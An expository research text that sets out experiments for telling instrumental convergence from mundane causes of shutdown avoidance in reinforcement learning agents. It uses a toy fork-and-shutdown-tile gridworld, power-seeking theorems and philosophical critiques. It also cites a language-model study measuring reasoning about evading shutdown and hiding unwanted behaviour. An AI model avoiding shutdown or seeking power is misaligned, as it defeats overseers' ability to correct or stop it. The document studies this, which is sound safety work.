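# Experimental designs for telling instrumental convergence from ordinary causes of misbehaviour in reinforcement learning

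## Two kinds of explanation for the same misbehaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour so that it receives more reward. Such agents sometimes do things their designers did not want, such as avoiding a shutdown or hoarding resources that the task does not require. One possible explanation, called instrumental convergence, is that these behaviours help with almost any goal, so agents with quite different goals end up sharing them. But an agent may also avoid shutdown for reasons unrelated to whether this helps with most goals, such as a badly specified reward, a misleading cue, a quirk of the learning algorithm or an unclear instruction, and the behaviour can look exactly the same from outside.

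The right fix depends on which explanation is correct. If a faulty reward caused the behaviour, correcting the reward should remove it. If the behaviour is useful for nearly every goal, a new reward will probably bring it back, so the designers need a safeguard that does not depend on which goal they chose.

### A fork, a shutdown tile and three rooms

An environment is a set of states, and at each step the agent chooses an action that takes it from its current state to the next. In a simple example, an agent at a fork has two actions. One takes it onto a shutdown tile, which ends its activity because no action leads off the tile. The other takes it around the tile into a hub, from which it can enter any of three rooms, A, B or C, and stay there. The designers wanted the agent to shut down when it reached the fork, but after training it always goes around the tile.

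The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, so "at the fork, go round" is part of a policy. The reward function is the rule that assigns a number to each state or action, and training tries to maximise these numbers over time. Since rewards arrive at different moments, training also needs a way of adding them up. The usual sum is the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

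Here R₁ is the reward after the next step, R₂ is the reward after the following step, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0, only R₁ counts.

Suppose the reward function gives 1 for every step in room B and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9. An agent that steps onto the tile gets no reward. An agent that goes round gets 0 in the hub and then 1 at every step, so its return from the fork is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Training will favour the detour even though the reward function contains no term for shutdown. With γ = 0 the advantage vanishes, because only the first step's reward counts and both the hub and the tile give 0. The advantage also depends on where the reward is. If the reward function gives 1 for every step on the tile and 0 elsewhere, stepping onto the tile returns 10 and going round returns 0.

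### The instrumental convergence thesis

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the best-known early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection and resource acquisition, unless something explicitly counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that some intermediate aims make success more likely for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

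An agent with the goal of playing good chess should try not to be turned off, because it can't play chess once it is off. This is roughly how Omohundro put it in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), and the argument applies to most other goals too. Bostrom points out that an agent can place no final value on its own survival and still have a reason to survive, since it can then act later on whatever it does value. Omohundro excludes what he calls "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, and the reward function that gives reward for standing on the tile is one of these. Bostrom dislikes the word "drives" because it suggests an inner tug of the kind people feel and sometimes resist. He observes that filing a tax return helps with most things a person might want from life, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

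*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls an action instrumental to an objective when it helps to achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental when it helps with a range of objectives. Going round the tile is instrumental for the agent whose reward lies in room B. It is convergently instrumental only if it also helps agents with other reward functions, such as those whose reward lies in room A or room C or is spread over several states, and a single agent with a single reward function cannot show that. Some researchers have long suspected that concern about instrumental convergence comes from picturing machines as people. Turner and colleagues answer them with theorems about optimal policies, and leave the step from optimal policies to learned ones for later work.

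### What training selected and what the agent represents

"It goes round the tile because that leads to reward" is ambiguous. It may be a training-level explanation, meaning that training reinforced the detour because the detour raised later reward. It may also be an agent-level explanation, meaning that the trained agent chooses the detour because it represents the detour as useful for its goal. Bostrom's thesis is agent-level. His agents pursue intermediate aims because they have instrumental reasons to, and he expects more intelligent agents to recognise such reasons more often.

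A habit can satisfy the training-level explanation without satisfying the agent-level one. Thousands of episodes might leave the agent with only a fixed response of going round the tile at the fork. Room B explains how the agent acquired this response, since training would not have strengthened it without the reward there. But the agent's choice at the fork does not depend on any expectation about room B. To test for such a habit, an experimenter could brick up all three rooms, let the agent find out that they are closed, and put it back at the fork. An agent acting from habit will still go round the tile, at least until further training weakens the habit. An agent that went round for the sake of the rooms no longer has that reason and may do something else.

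Psychologists have separated these two kinds of explanation experimentally in animals. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets, and made one group ill with an injection after eating, until those rats refused the pellets altogether. When the lever was returned, now disconnected from the dispenser, these rats pressed it less than the others from the start, although pressing had never made them ill. This suggests they had been pressing to get the pellets. A year later Adams found that the effect depends on practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses before the illness cut back sharply, while rats that had made 500 went on pressing much as before. The pellets explain why both groups learned to press, but they seem to explain why the rats were still pressing only in the less practised group, and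 some psychologists dispute even that.

Reinforcement learning has a similar contrast between model-free and model-based algorithms. Model-free algorithms act on a stored policy, or on a stored record of how much reward each action has led to in each state. Model-based algorithms use a model of what leads to what to work out a course of action, so a change in the model changes the behaviour without further practice. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal definition of intention that closely fits the agent-level idea. It says that an agent intends the outcomes that provide its reasons for choosing its policy. Any agent on its way to room B stays active, but under this definition it intends to stay active only if staying active is among its reasons for going there, which is much harder to prove than that it stayed active.

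### Six mundane rivals

A mundane explanation of a behaviour does not rely on the behaviour being useful for a wide range of goals. At least six such explanations could account for the detour.

- The reward pays for the act itself. To encourage exploration the designers gave a small bonus for entering the hub, and the agent collects it whether or not the rooms are worth anything.
- A cue went together with reward in training. The floor on the way to the paying room was always green, and the agent follows green floor, which here happens to lead round the tile.
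- Exploration or optimisation took an accidental turn. The tile would have paid just as well, but early in training the agent stumbled into room B and afterwards hardly ever tried the tile again.
- The algorithm or its data lean one way. Episodes that end on the tile are short and contribute few steps to the training data, so the updates mostly reflect the long episodes that run on in a room.
- The agent brought a habit from pretraining. Its network had earlier learned to imitate people walking through buildings, who step round things on the floor, and the later training never gave it cause to change.
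- The agent misreads an instruction. Its orders, in words, are to finish the work in room B and to stop at the tile, and it takes the stopping to come after the work.

Several of these explanations can hold at once, and a mundane cause may well start a behaviour that later turns out to be useful. The evidence for some is stronger than for others. A misread instruction remains a possible explanation for the results of the shutdown experiments on language models. An experiment in a small maze, discussed below, cleanly demonstrates the effect of a cue. Recent evidence from a language model supports the inherited habit, although the behaviour studied was written answers rather than steps in an environment.

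That evidence comes from *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), which tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at sixteen points in its training. Each time, a second model judged whether its answers to the same 76 tasks contained instrumentally convergent reasoning, such as evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. After the model was trained to imitate example answers, 25% of its answers contained such reasoning. The figure was 38% after it was tuned on preferences between answers. Reinforcement learning then began, on problems whose solutions a program can check. The rate climbed to 46% around step 200, then fell to 12% in the final model. Testing the model only at its peak and attributing the result to reinforcement learning would miss that most of the rate was present beforehand.

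The absolute figures are somewhat uncertain. With 76 tasks, the 95% interval around the first figure runs from about 16% to 36%, and two judge models agreed on only 69% of the answers on average. Alparslan and colleagues stress that a positive score shows that such reasoning appeared in the output, but does not establish that the model has a corresponding goal.

### Why watching longer does not decide

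All these explanations, ordinary or not, predict that the agent will go round the tile at the fork. Watching a thousand more episodes would make an observer more certain that it does, but would not help show why, because the explanations make the same predictions for every situation the observer sees. Their predictions differ only in situations that do not normally arise, such as a fork with no green floor, a hub whose rooms are closed, or a reward function that rewards something else.

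Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) give a clear example of this in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*. They used a T-shaped maze with a reward pill at the end of one arm and a floor of either grass or sand. They trained agent A only in mazes where sand went with a pill on the left and grass with a pill on the right, and agent B in all four combinations. Then, as an analyst who didn't know how either agent was trained, they watched both in mazes with the same pairings as agent A's training. Both almost always went to the pill. When it was on the left, each agent went left with an estimated probability of 0.996; when it was on the right, A went right with probability 0.987 and B with 0.996.

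Next the experimenters set the pill's position independently of the floor. Agent B still found the pill with probability 0.996. Agent A was now close to chance, going left for a pill on the left with probability 0.536 and right for a pill on the right with probability 0.473. Agent A had learned to follow the floor, so when the experimenters set the floor instead, the floor almost completely determined which way A went, while B went each way about half the time.

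The calculation shows where the watching went wrong. Write P(left | pill left) for how often the agent goes left in episodes where the pill happens to be on the left, and P(left | do(pill left)) for how often it goes left when the experimenters put the pill there. The second quantity is

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | floor, pill left) × P(floor),

where the sum runs over the two kinds of floor. Each floor counts according to how common it is overall. In mere observation each floor counts according to how often it accompanies a pill on the left, and in the mazes agent A knew, that is always for sand and never for grass. The observer therefore never learns what the agent does with grass underfoot and a pill on the left, however many episodes go by. Sometimes the world will vary the floor of its own accord and the observer gets lucky. But then something else may have varied along with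 it, and the same doubt returns.

The detour at the fork needs the same kind of test. Experimenters have to change the floor to check whether the agent is following green, and remove what the rooms offer to check whether it is after them. The maze had only two candidate explanations, and the experimenters had planted the misleading one themselves. An experiment can rule out only the explanations that someone thought to test, and Déletang and colleagues note that finding out what an agent relies on can be much harder than finding out that it ignores the intended criterion.

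Instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals, so testing it takes more than experiments on one trained agent. Experimenters can change the floor or close the rooms to learn what that agent's detour depends on. To learn whether most goals would produce the detour, they have to change the reward function and train new agents. They also have to repeat each training run with different random seeds, the numbers that fix chance elements such as the initial weights and the course of exploration. Otherwise, they may mistake an accident in one run for an effect of the goal.

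## What instrumental convergence predicts about trained agents

Training new agents on new reward functions tests the thesis only if we first work out how many of the agents should go round the tile. The phrase "a wide range of goals" is too vague for any result to contradict it. Turner and colleagues made it precise for agents that act optimally, and their definitions can be used to calculate a number for the fork. Applying that number to trained agents requires further assumptions, some of which are hard to believe.

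### How many reward functions favour the detour

A policy is optimal for a reward function if no other policy gets a higher return from any state. Suppose an experimenter draws a reward function R at random from some distribution. Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action as the chance that the draw makes it a best choice:

P(s, a, γ) = probability that some policy optimal for R and γ takes action a in state s

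For the fork, let each state receive its own reward, independently and from the same continuous distribution, so that exact ties practically never occur. As before, the tile pays on every step the agent spends there. The rooms have no way out. Write T for the tile's reward, H for the hub's, and M for the largest of the three rooms' rewards. Stepping onto the tile returns T + γT + γ²T + …, which equals T/(1 − γ). Going round returns H once and then M on every later step, which comes to H + γM/(1 − γ). Multiplying both by 1 − γ shows that going round is better when

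(1 − γ)H + γM > T.

At γ = 0, the condition reduces to H > T. Both rewards come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be larger, and going round is optimal for 1/2 of reward functions. As γ approaches 1, the hub's one-time reward stops mattering and the condition becomes M > T. The highest of the four remaining rewards is equally likely to be on the tile or in any one of the three rooms, so going round is optimal for 3/4 of reward functions.

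Between these extremes, the answer depends on the distribution of rewards. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the left side of the inequality also lies between 0 and 1, and the chance that T falls below it equals that side's average. H averages 1/2 and the largest of three uniform draws averages 3/4, so the chance is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4, or 72.5% at γ = 0.9.

If training finds nearly optimal policies, the share of agents that go round should rise with both γ and the number of rooms. With n rooms and γ near 1, the share should be about n/(n + 1), which is 1/2 for one room and 9/10 for nine. An experimenter can therefore vary γ and the number of rooms and check the predicted share each time.

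Turner and colleagues also define a measure of how much a state lets an agent achieve, averaged over the goals it might have:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the highest return obtainable from s, including the reward for s, and E is the average over draws of R. The formula subtracts R(s) because an agent already in s cannot control that reward. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is the average reward per step that an optimal agent can expect from its next step onwards, with later steps weighted less.

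With uniform rewards, the tile has POWER 1/2, because an agent there can collect only that tile's reward. The hub has POWER 3/4, the average reward from the best of three rooms. This is an amount of reward, and it equals the share of reward functions calculated above only by coincidence. An action is POWER-seeking compared with another if it leads to states with more POWER. Such an action is usually also optimal for most reward functions, but Turner and colleagues describe an environment where it is a suboptimal detour for most of them. This can happen because POWER is a mean, so large gains under a few reward functions can raise it, whereas optimality probability depends only on whether an action is best under each reward function.

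### Most reward functions, but not all

Both quantities depend on the distribution over reward functions. If every reward function drawn from it rewards only the tile, going round the tile is never optimal, and the tile has more POWER than the hub. Turner and colleagues used a symmetry to define "most" in a way that does not depend on the choice of distribution.

If a reward function makes the tile the better choice in the long run, swapping the tile's reward with that of room A, B or C makes the detour better, because the highest reward then lies in that room. Each reward function that favours the tile thus has three rearranged versions that favour the detour, and no version appears twice, since the highest reward ends up in a different room each time. Among all the ways of distributing a given set of rewards over the states, the detour is therefore the better choice at least three times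 as often as the tile.

The argument requires the detour to offer everything the tile offers, up to a relabelling of states. Relabelling one room as the tile meets this requirement and leaves two rooms over. Turner and colleagues' theorem for forks like this one applies to long-run average reward, the limiting case γ = 1. Their stronger results hold at every γ but require symmetries that few environments have.

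"Most" allows for exceptions, which an experimenter can use. The value margin of a behaviour is the best return obtainable with it minus the best return obtainable without it, under a given reward function. At γ = 0.9, the detour's value margin is 9 for the agent with its reward in room B and −10 for an agent with its reward on the tile. The theory predicts that agents take the detour where the margin is positive and shut down where it is negative, so an agent that steps onto the tile because doing so gives the highest return is not a counterexample. If every agent took the detour, including those with their best reward on the tile, something other than usefulness would have to explain it.

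Turner and colleagues acknowledge a weakness here. Their "most" gives equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, but designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some rearrangements are much more likely than others.

### Retargetable training

Trained agents are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that instrumental convergence does not require them to be. The paper treats the whole training process as a function that takes in a setting, such as a reward function, and outputs policies with certain probabilities. The process is retargetable from the tile to the rooms if, whenever a setting produces mostly agents that take the tile, some rearrangement of that setting produces mostly agents that go to the rooms. If there are n such rearrangements, all leading to distinct settings, then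 within any family of rearranged settings, at least n times as many favour the rooms as favour the tile. The proof uses the same counting argument as before, with "training tends to produce" in place of "is optimal".

In their example, Pac-Man has a ghost on one side and a cherry and an apple on the other. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to death, cherry and apple in six ways. Two of these give the 10 to death and four give it to a fruit, so an agent that always chooses the outcome with the highest utility dies in two cases and survives in four.

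The condition is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. A Pac-Man that picks one of the three outcomes at random ignores its utilities, yet Turner and Tadepalli count it as retargetable because it ends up with a fruit two times in three under every setting. Their example of a procedure that is not retargetable is a "stubborn" one that always chooses death. At the fork, an agent that picked its final resting place at random from the tile and the three rooms would go round 75% of the time, the same share the theory predicts for optimal agents with γ near 1. Only a breakdown by value margin distinguishes the two, because the random agent goes round 75% of the time whatever its reward function, while optimal agents always go round when the margin is positive and never when it is negative.

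Turner and Tadepalli attribute retargetability to the training process and power-seeking to the resulting policy. Their argument therefore supports a training-level explanation and requires no assumptions about what the agent represents. Whether a particular algorithm is retargetable is an empirical question. Suppose that room C is at the end of a long corridor, and agents almost never reach it by exploring. Most of them will then learn nothing when the tile's reward is moved to room C. Only the swaps with A and B still work, so the guaranteed ratio falls from three to two.

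Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable learning algorithms will be more retargetable. Turner (2022) writes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that their results also imply that the share of settings leading to power-seeking grows with the power at stake. The formula n/(n + 1) is a small-scale example of this pattern.

### Goals that fit the training

An agent may learn a goal that differs from the reward function used to train it. In the video game CoinRun, for example, experimenters trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the end of the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" therefore fitted its training equally well. When the experimenters later put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

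Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, call the collection of all such goals the training-compatible goal set. It contains every reward function under which the trained agent's action was optimal in each state it visited during training. They then consider the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training never reached the shutdown state or the states beyond, so the agent's training behaviour is still optimal if rewards are swapped among those states. The resulting reward functions therefore remain in the set, and the counting argument applies again. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown, leaving ties aside. For an agent trained elsewhere and put at the fork for the first time, the figure would again be 3/4.

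The resemblance to the earlier 3/4 is a little misleading, because Krakovna and Kramar let the shutdown state give its reward only once. Their argument requires the total discounted reward from going to a room to exceed that room's undiscounted reward for a single step. At the fork this holds for any γ above 1/2, and 3/4 is then a lower bound on the true share, which may be much higher. With uniformly distributed rewards and γ = 0.9, shutting down is best only if T is greater than H + 9M, which happens about 7 times in 100,000. When the shutdown state gave its reward on every step, shutting down was best 27.5% of the time at the same fork with the same rewards.

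An experimenter has to settle this detail before predicting anything. If the episode ends at the tile, so that the agent receives the tile's reward only once, and no reward is negative, nearly every agent should go around it, and the number of rooms will hardly matter. If every step gives a negative reward, the prediction can reverse, because shutting down is the quickest way to stop those penalties.

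Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that no reward is negative, that the discount factor γ is high, and that the agent cannot return from the new situation to any state it encountered in training. They also assume that the agent learns a goal, by which they mean an internal representation of the outcomes it favours and disfavours. Their prediction is therefore agent-level and does not cover an agent that learned only a fixed response at forks.

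The assumption most open to doubt is that training picks one of the compatible goals at random, with equal probability. Networks probably learn some goals far more readily than others. The CoinRun agent ran to a place that had always coincided with reward, which is the misleading cue from the list of mundane explanations. If such cues decide which goal an agent learns, counting the compatible goals does little to predict which one it will have.

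### What the philosophers dispute

Bostrom argues that because certain aims are useful, agents will pursue them, and some philosophers question that step. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his own ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. The fork doesn't test for this problem, because the agent gives up nothing by going through the hub. Subtracting some reward when the agent enters the hub would bring the experiment closer to testing whether agents pursue useful aims.

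Gallow imagines a superintelligence with randomly chosen desires and asks whether it is more likely than chance (1/n for n available acts) to choose a given act. He finds that it is biased towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that leave less to chance or allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival or resources as such.

At the fork, his conclusion fits the counting argument well, because going round leaves the agent more choices. If two of the rooms are bricked up, the agent can still stay active by going round, but it no longer has a choice of rooms. With γ near 1 and a tile that gives reward on every step, the share of reward functions favouring the detour then drops to 1/2. The counting argument therefore supports keeping options open, and supports staying active only as a means to that.

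In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that critics should object to his probability distribution over desires, and asks which distribution they would use instead. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partially defends the instrumental convergence thesis with fewer assumptions about the distribution. He responds to both Gallow and Thorstad's argument in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility and that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one they value. On his simplest definition, an agent gains power when it keeps every option it had, including gambles between outcomes, and acquires new ones. He proves that these agents are more likely than not to choose more power in this sense. Survival roughly qualifies, because a surviving agent can usually bring about whatever would have happened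 without it by choosing not to act.

Real choices that offer new options usually close off old ones, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict every choice in such cases. In a version of his example with four possible outcomes, an agent can either rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, or raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and 5/6 from raising a good one. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, gets 1/3 from ruling out a bad outcome and 1/2 from raising the good one. Which option most agents prefer therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

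Experiments with random reward functions have the same problem. A study that always puts one reward in one state trains agents that only one state satisfies, and its results may not hold for agents that mostly need to avoid one bad state. Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is useful for almost any goal, but agents in gridworlds rarely have that chance.

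In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises a different difficulty: arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. For agents trained on a known reward function, the return can serve as that account, but the difficulty remains when someone has to guess the goal from the agent's behaviour.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, emphasises above all that an argument for catastrophe needs a strong version of the thesis, in which agents pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says that money would be useful to him, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it, because he values other things too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who take such arguments more seriously, concede that an AI might want power without wanting it strongly enough to seek human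 extinction. A finding that agents in a small maze avoid a shutdown tile does little to settle this dispute.

Thorstad also objects to the counting itself, because an agent acts on the values it has, and the number of rearrangements of those values that would favour something else does not directly change what it does. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit a crime.

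This objection has a good answer in experiments with random reward functions. The experimenter trains an agent on each of the rearranged rewards, so the count is relevant to what those agents will do. The objection mostly stands for systems whose designers chose the reward with care. Krakovna and Kramar partly address it by counting only goals that fit the training, but it still applies because they treat those goals as equally likely.

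Thorstad gives the example of Dreamland, a region of many connected states that replaces the shutdown state. Agents can never leave it and do only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If a Dreamland of nine states replaced the fork's tile, only 1/4 of reward functions would favour the rooms, because nine of the twelve long-run rewards would lie in Dreamland. Agents might then go to Dreamland, in which case adding one would be an easy remedy for the danger. But a sophisticated agent might value all those states about equally, and then counting states would not be a good guide to its behaviour.

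For agents trained on known rewards, the result depends on which states the experimenter allows to have their own rewards. If each of Dreamland's nine states gets an independent reward, the share is 1/4. If all nine share a single reward, Dreamland is equivalent to one tile and the share returns to 3/4. A report of the experiment should therefore include this choice along with the result.

### What each explanation predicts

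An experimenter can test the detour in four ways. The goal-randomization test samples new reward functions and trains a new agent on each. An environment ablation removes the benefit, here by closing the rooms, and trains new agents. A counterfactual reset puts a trained agent back at the fork after a change, as in the earlier test for habit. The experimenter can also repeat the original training with new random seeds.

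The table lists what each explanation predicts on its own, assuming that γ is near 1, the tile gives reward on every step, and training usually finds a policy with a high return. When the rooms are closed, an agent whose only reward was in room B gains nothing either way, so the strongest possible prediction is "no steady preference".

The training-level and agent-level accounts differ mainly in the reset column. Rewards also teach agents to follow cues, so the misleading-cue explanation predicts much the same behaviour as the training-level account until the experimenter repaints the floor. A misread instruction is hard to rule out because closing the rooms removes both the work the agent meant to finish and the benefit of staying active.

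| Explanation | New reward functions, new agents | Rooms closed, new agents | Trained agent back at the fork, rooms closed | Same training, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-level account | Detour where its value margin is positive, tile where it is negative | No steady preference | Detour continues until further training weakens it | Detour in nearly all runs |
| Agent-level account | The same, if agents learn the goal that the reward expresses | No steady preference | Detour becomes less common at once | Detour in most runs, with exceptions where a run led to another goal |
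| Reward pays for the act itself | Detour depends on the hub bonus, even if the rooms pay nothing | Detour continues | Detour continues | Detour in nearly all runs |
| Misleading cue | Detour where green floor still goes with reward | No steady preference | Detour continues; repainting the floor redirects the agent | Detour in nearly all runs |
| Accident of exploration or optimisation | Only a loose link between detour and value margin | Detour in some agents, by chance | Detour continues | Detour in some runs, tile in others |
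| Leaning of the algorithm or its data | Detour too common, even where the tile pays somewhat more | Detour continues if it still makes episodes longer | Detour continues | Detour in nearly all runs, until the algorithm changes |
| Habit from pretraining | Detour persists where the new reward barely discourages it | Detour continues | Detour continues | Detour in nearly all runs that start from the same pretrained network |
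| Misread instruction | Detour continues while the wording stays the same | Uncertain, since the work in room B is now impossible | Uncertain for the same reason; clearer wording stops the detour | Detour in nearly all runs |

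## Training on many goals: the goal-randomization test

The goal-randomization test checks whether agents take the detour when it earns more reward and step onto the tile when it does not. The experimenter samples many reward functions, each counting as one goal, trains separate agents on each, and records which agents take the detour.

Only the goal changes between runs, while the map, the learning algorithm and its settings, the discount factor γ and the length of training stay the same. Training one network on all the goals, with the current goal as an extra input, takes less compute. But that network can reuse a detour it learned for one goal when it pursues the others, and forty goals would then yield far fewer than forty independent results.

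### Setting up the test

Before training any agents, the experimenter writes down what will count as the behaviour. At the fork, this could be entering the hub in at least 90 of 100 test episodes, with random exploration switched off. In a richer environment, agents pick up many odd habits, and an experimenter who watches them before defining the behaviour will be tempted to choose whichever habit most of them share and call it convergent.

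The sampled reward functions must never reward the detour itself, so the hub gives 0 in all of them. This is easy to get wrong when the rewards come from a learned model. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained on Atari games in 2018 with learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key, and the game ends once it completes the level. The learned reward function also gave reward at the top rung, a step on the way to the key, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely. If an experimenter sampled many such reward functions, standing on the ladder would look useful for every goal, when in fact each function rewarded it directly.

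For each reward function R, the experimenter then computes the detour's value margin:

M(R) = Q*(fork, go round) − Q*(fork, shutdown tile)

Q*(s, a) is the highest return an agent can get by taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Let b be the reward in the best of the three rooms and T the tile's reward, both paid on every step. Since the hub gives 0, going round returns γb/(1 − γ) and the tile returns T/(1 − γ), so

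M(R) = (γb − T)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and a tile that gives 0, the margin is 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 if the rooms give 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2. If they give −0.2, −0.5 and −0.9, the margin is 9 × (−0.2) = −1.8, because an agent in the hub has to enter one of the rooms and the best one gives −0.2.

In an environment with a few thousand states, value iteration finds Q* without any training. It starts with a guess for every state and action, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the next reward plus γ times the best current guess for the state that follows, until the guesses stop changing. In larger environments, the margin can only be estimated. An experimenter could train some agents with the tile walled off and others with the detour walled off, then subtract one group's best return from the other's. Either group may fall short of the true optimum, so a small estimated margin can easily have the wrong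 sign.

The experimenter then trains several agents on each reward function, using a different random seed for each agent. Five agents trained on the same reward function still represent only one goal, so one simple rule is to count the goal as producing the detour if most of them take it. The number of seeds needed depends on how much the runs vary.

### Checking competence without fixing the result

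An agent that learned nothing gives no evidence either way, so the experimenter has to check that training worked. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses a strict check for PPO and DQN, two common deep reinforcement learning algorithms. The researchers ran evaluation episodes throughout training and stopped when the total reward in an evaluation equalled the optimal return. During these episodes, PPO agents took their most probable action instead of sampling one.

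Applying that check at the fork would ruin the test, because only agents that took the better action there would remain. An agent that steps onto the tile when going round returns 5.4 gets 0 and fails, as does an agent that goes round when this returns −1.8. The remaining agents' behaviour would match the value margin perfectly, whatever caused it.

The experimenter therefore has to measure competence somewhere other than the decision under study. One option is to start the agent in the hub and see whether it enters the best room. This test is fair only if some training episodes also begin in the hub, since an agent that rightly prefers the tile would otherwise rarely see the rooms. The experimenter should also report the results for all agents, including those that failed the check.

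An action's Q* value can also include rewards that agents may never find. Turner and colleagues imagine a state with 10^(10^10) actions. One action leads to one state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An agent that explores at random will almost certainly never discover the two rare actions. If the detour's value margin is positive only because of rewards reached through those two actions, we shouldn't expect trained agents to take the detour.

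### Why the overall rate misleads

In a hypothetical finished test with 40 goals, the detour has a positive value margin for 30 of them but not for the other 10. The table gives three invented results.

| Pattern | Detour where it pays (30 goals) | Detour where it does not (10 goals) | Overall rate | Difference between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 (93%) | 1 (10%) | 72.5% | 83 points |
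| B | 28 (93%) | 9 (90%) | 92.5% | 3 points |
| C | 15 (50%) | 5 (50%) | 50% | 0 points |

Pattern B is much weaker evidence for instrumental convergence than pattern A, although it would look like the strongest evidence if we measured only how often agents avoided shutdown. In pattern B, agents take the detour almost as often when it loses reward as when it gains reward, so its usefulness can't explain why they take it. In pattern A, they mostly avoid the detour when it loses reward. The agents took the action with the higher return for 37 of the 40 goals in pattern A and for 29 in pattern B. Always taking the detour would have given the higher return for 30 goals.

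Chance could easily produce the small difference in pattern B. If 37 detours fell on the 40 goals at random, nine or fewer would land on the 10 unfavourable goals 59% of the time. Pattern A has 29 detours, and the probability that at most one would land on those 10 goals by chance is about 2 in a million.

Pattern C shows no connection with usefulness either, and is what coin tosses would produce. The competence check matters most here. If the agents choose the best room when started in the hub, they learned about the rooms but still ignored them at the fork. If they can't, training probably failed, and the test gives little evidence for either explanation.

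One detour in ten unfavourable goals gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 40% for the true rate. The experimenter can narrow this interval by sampling until there are 20 goals of each kind. The overall rate in that sample won't match the original distribution, but weighting the rate for each kind by its original share, here 3/4 and 1/4, corrects for this.

The sign of the margin also leaves out how much is at stake. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the human power to override an agent lowers the expected attainment of almost any goal the agent holds as settled. He concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict behaviour. A goal-randomization test can measure the effect of size by fitting a curve to the results, such as

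P(detour) = 1/(1 + e^−(a + kM)),

where M is the value margin, k measures how strongly behaviour follows it, and a measures a general leaning towards the detour. With a = 0 and k = 1, agents go round 95% of the time at a margin of 3 and 5% of the time at −3. With a = 2.5 and k = 0, they go round 92% of the time whatever the margin, which is close to pattern B. With a = 2 and k = 1 both forces are at work, and agents reach an even split only when the tile returns 2 more than the detour. An experimenter who recorded only signs might mistake this mixture for either of the simpler cases, depending on which margins happened to be common in the sample.

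### The reward distribution sets the expected answer

Suppose shutdown is worth 0 and each room's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. The detour is optimal if at least one room has a positive reward. Each room's reward is negative with probability 1/2, so all three are negative with probability 1/8, and the detour is optimal for 7/8 of goals. If the rewards were instead drawn only from negative values, the detour would not be optimal for any goal.

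More generally, if each room is positive with probability p, the detour is optimal for 1 − (1 − p)³ of goals, which is 49% at p = 0.2 and 99% at p = 0.8. An experimenter can therefore get almost any rate of shutdown avoidance from perfectly competent agents by choosing p. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) describes the same reversal for an agent with an off-switch. If being switched off gives a return of 0, an agent that expects positive future reward has an incentive to avoid it, and one that expects negative reward has an incentive to seek it. A result such as "88% of agents avoided shutdown" means little without knowing what share of the sampled goals favoured avoidance.

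The next table gives this share for several distributions. The hub always gives 0, and the tile and rooms pay on every step.

| How the rewards arise | Detour optimal at γ = 0.9 | Detour optimal at γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tile 0; each room uniform from −1 to 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
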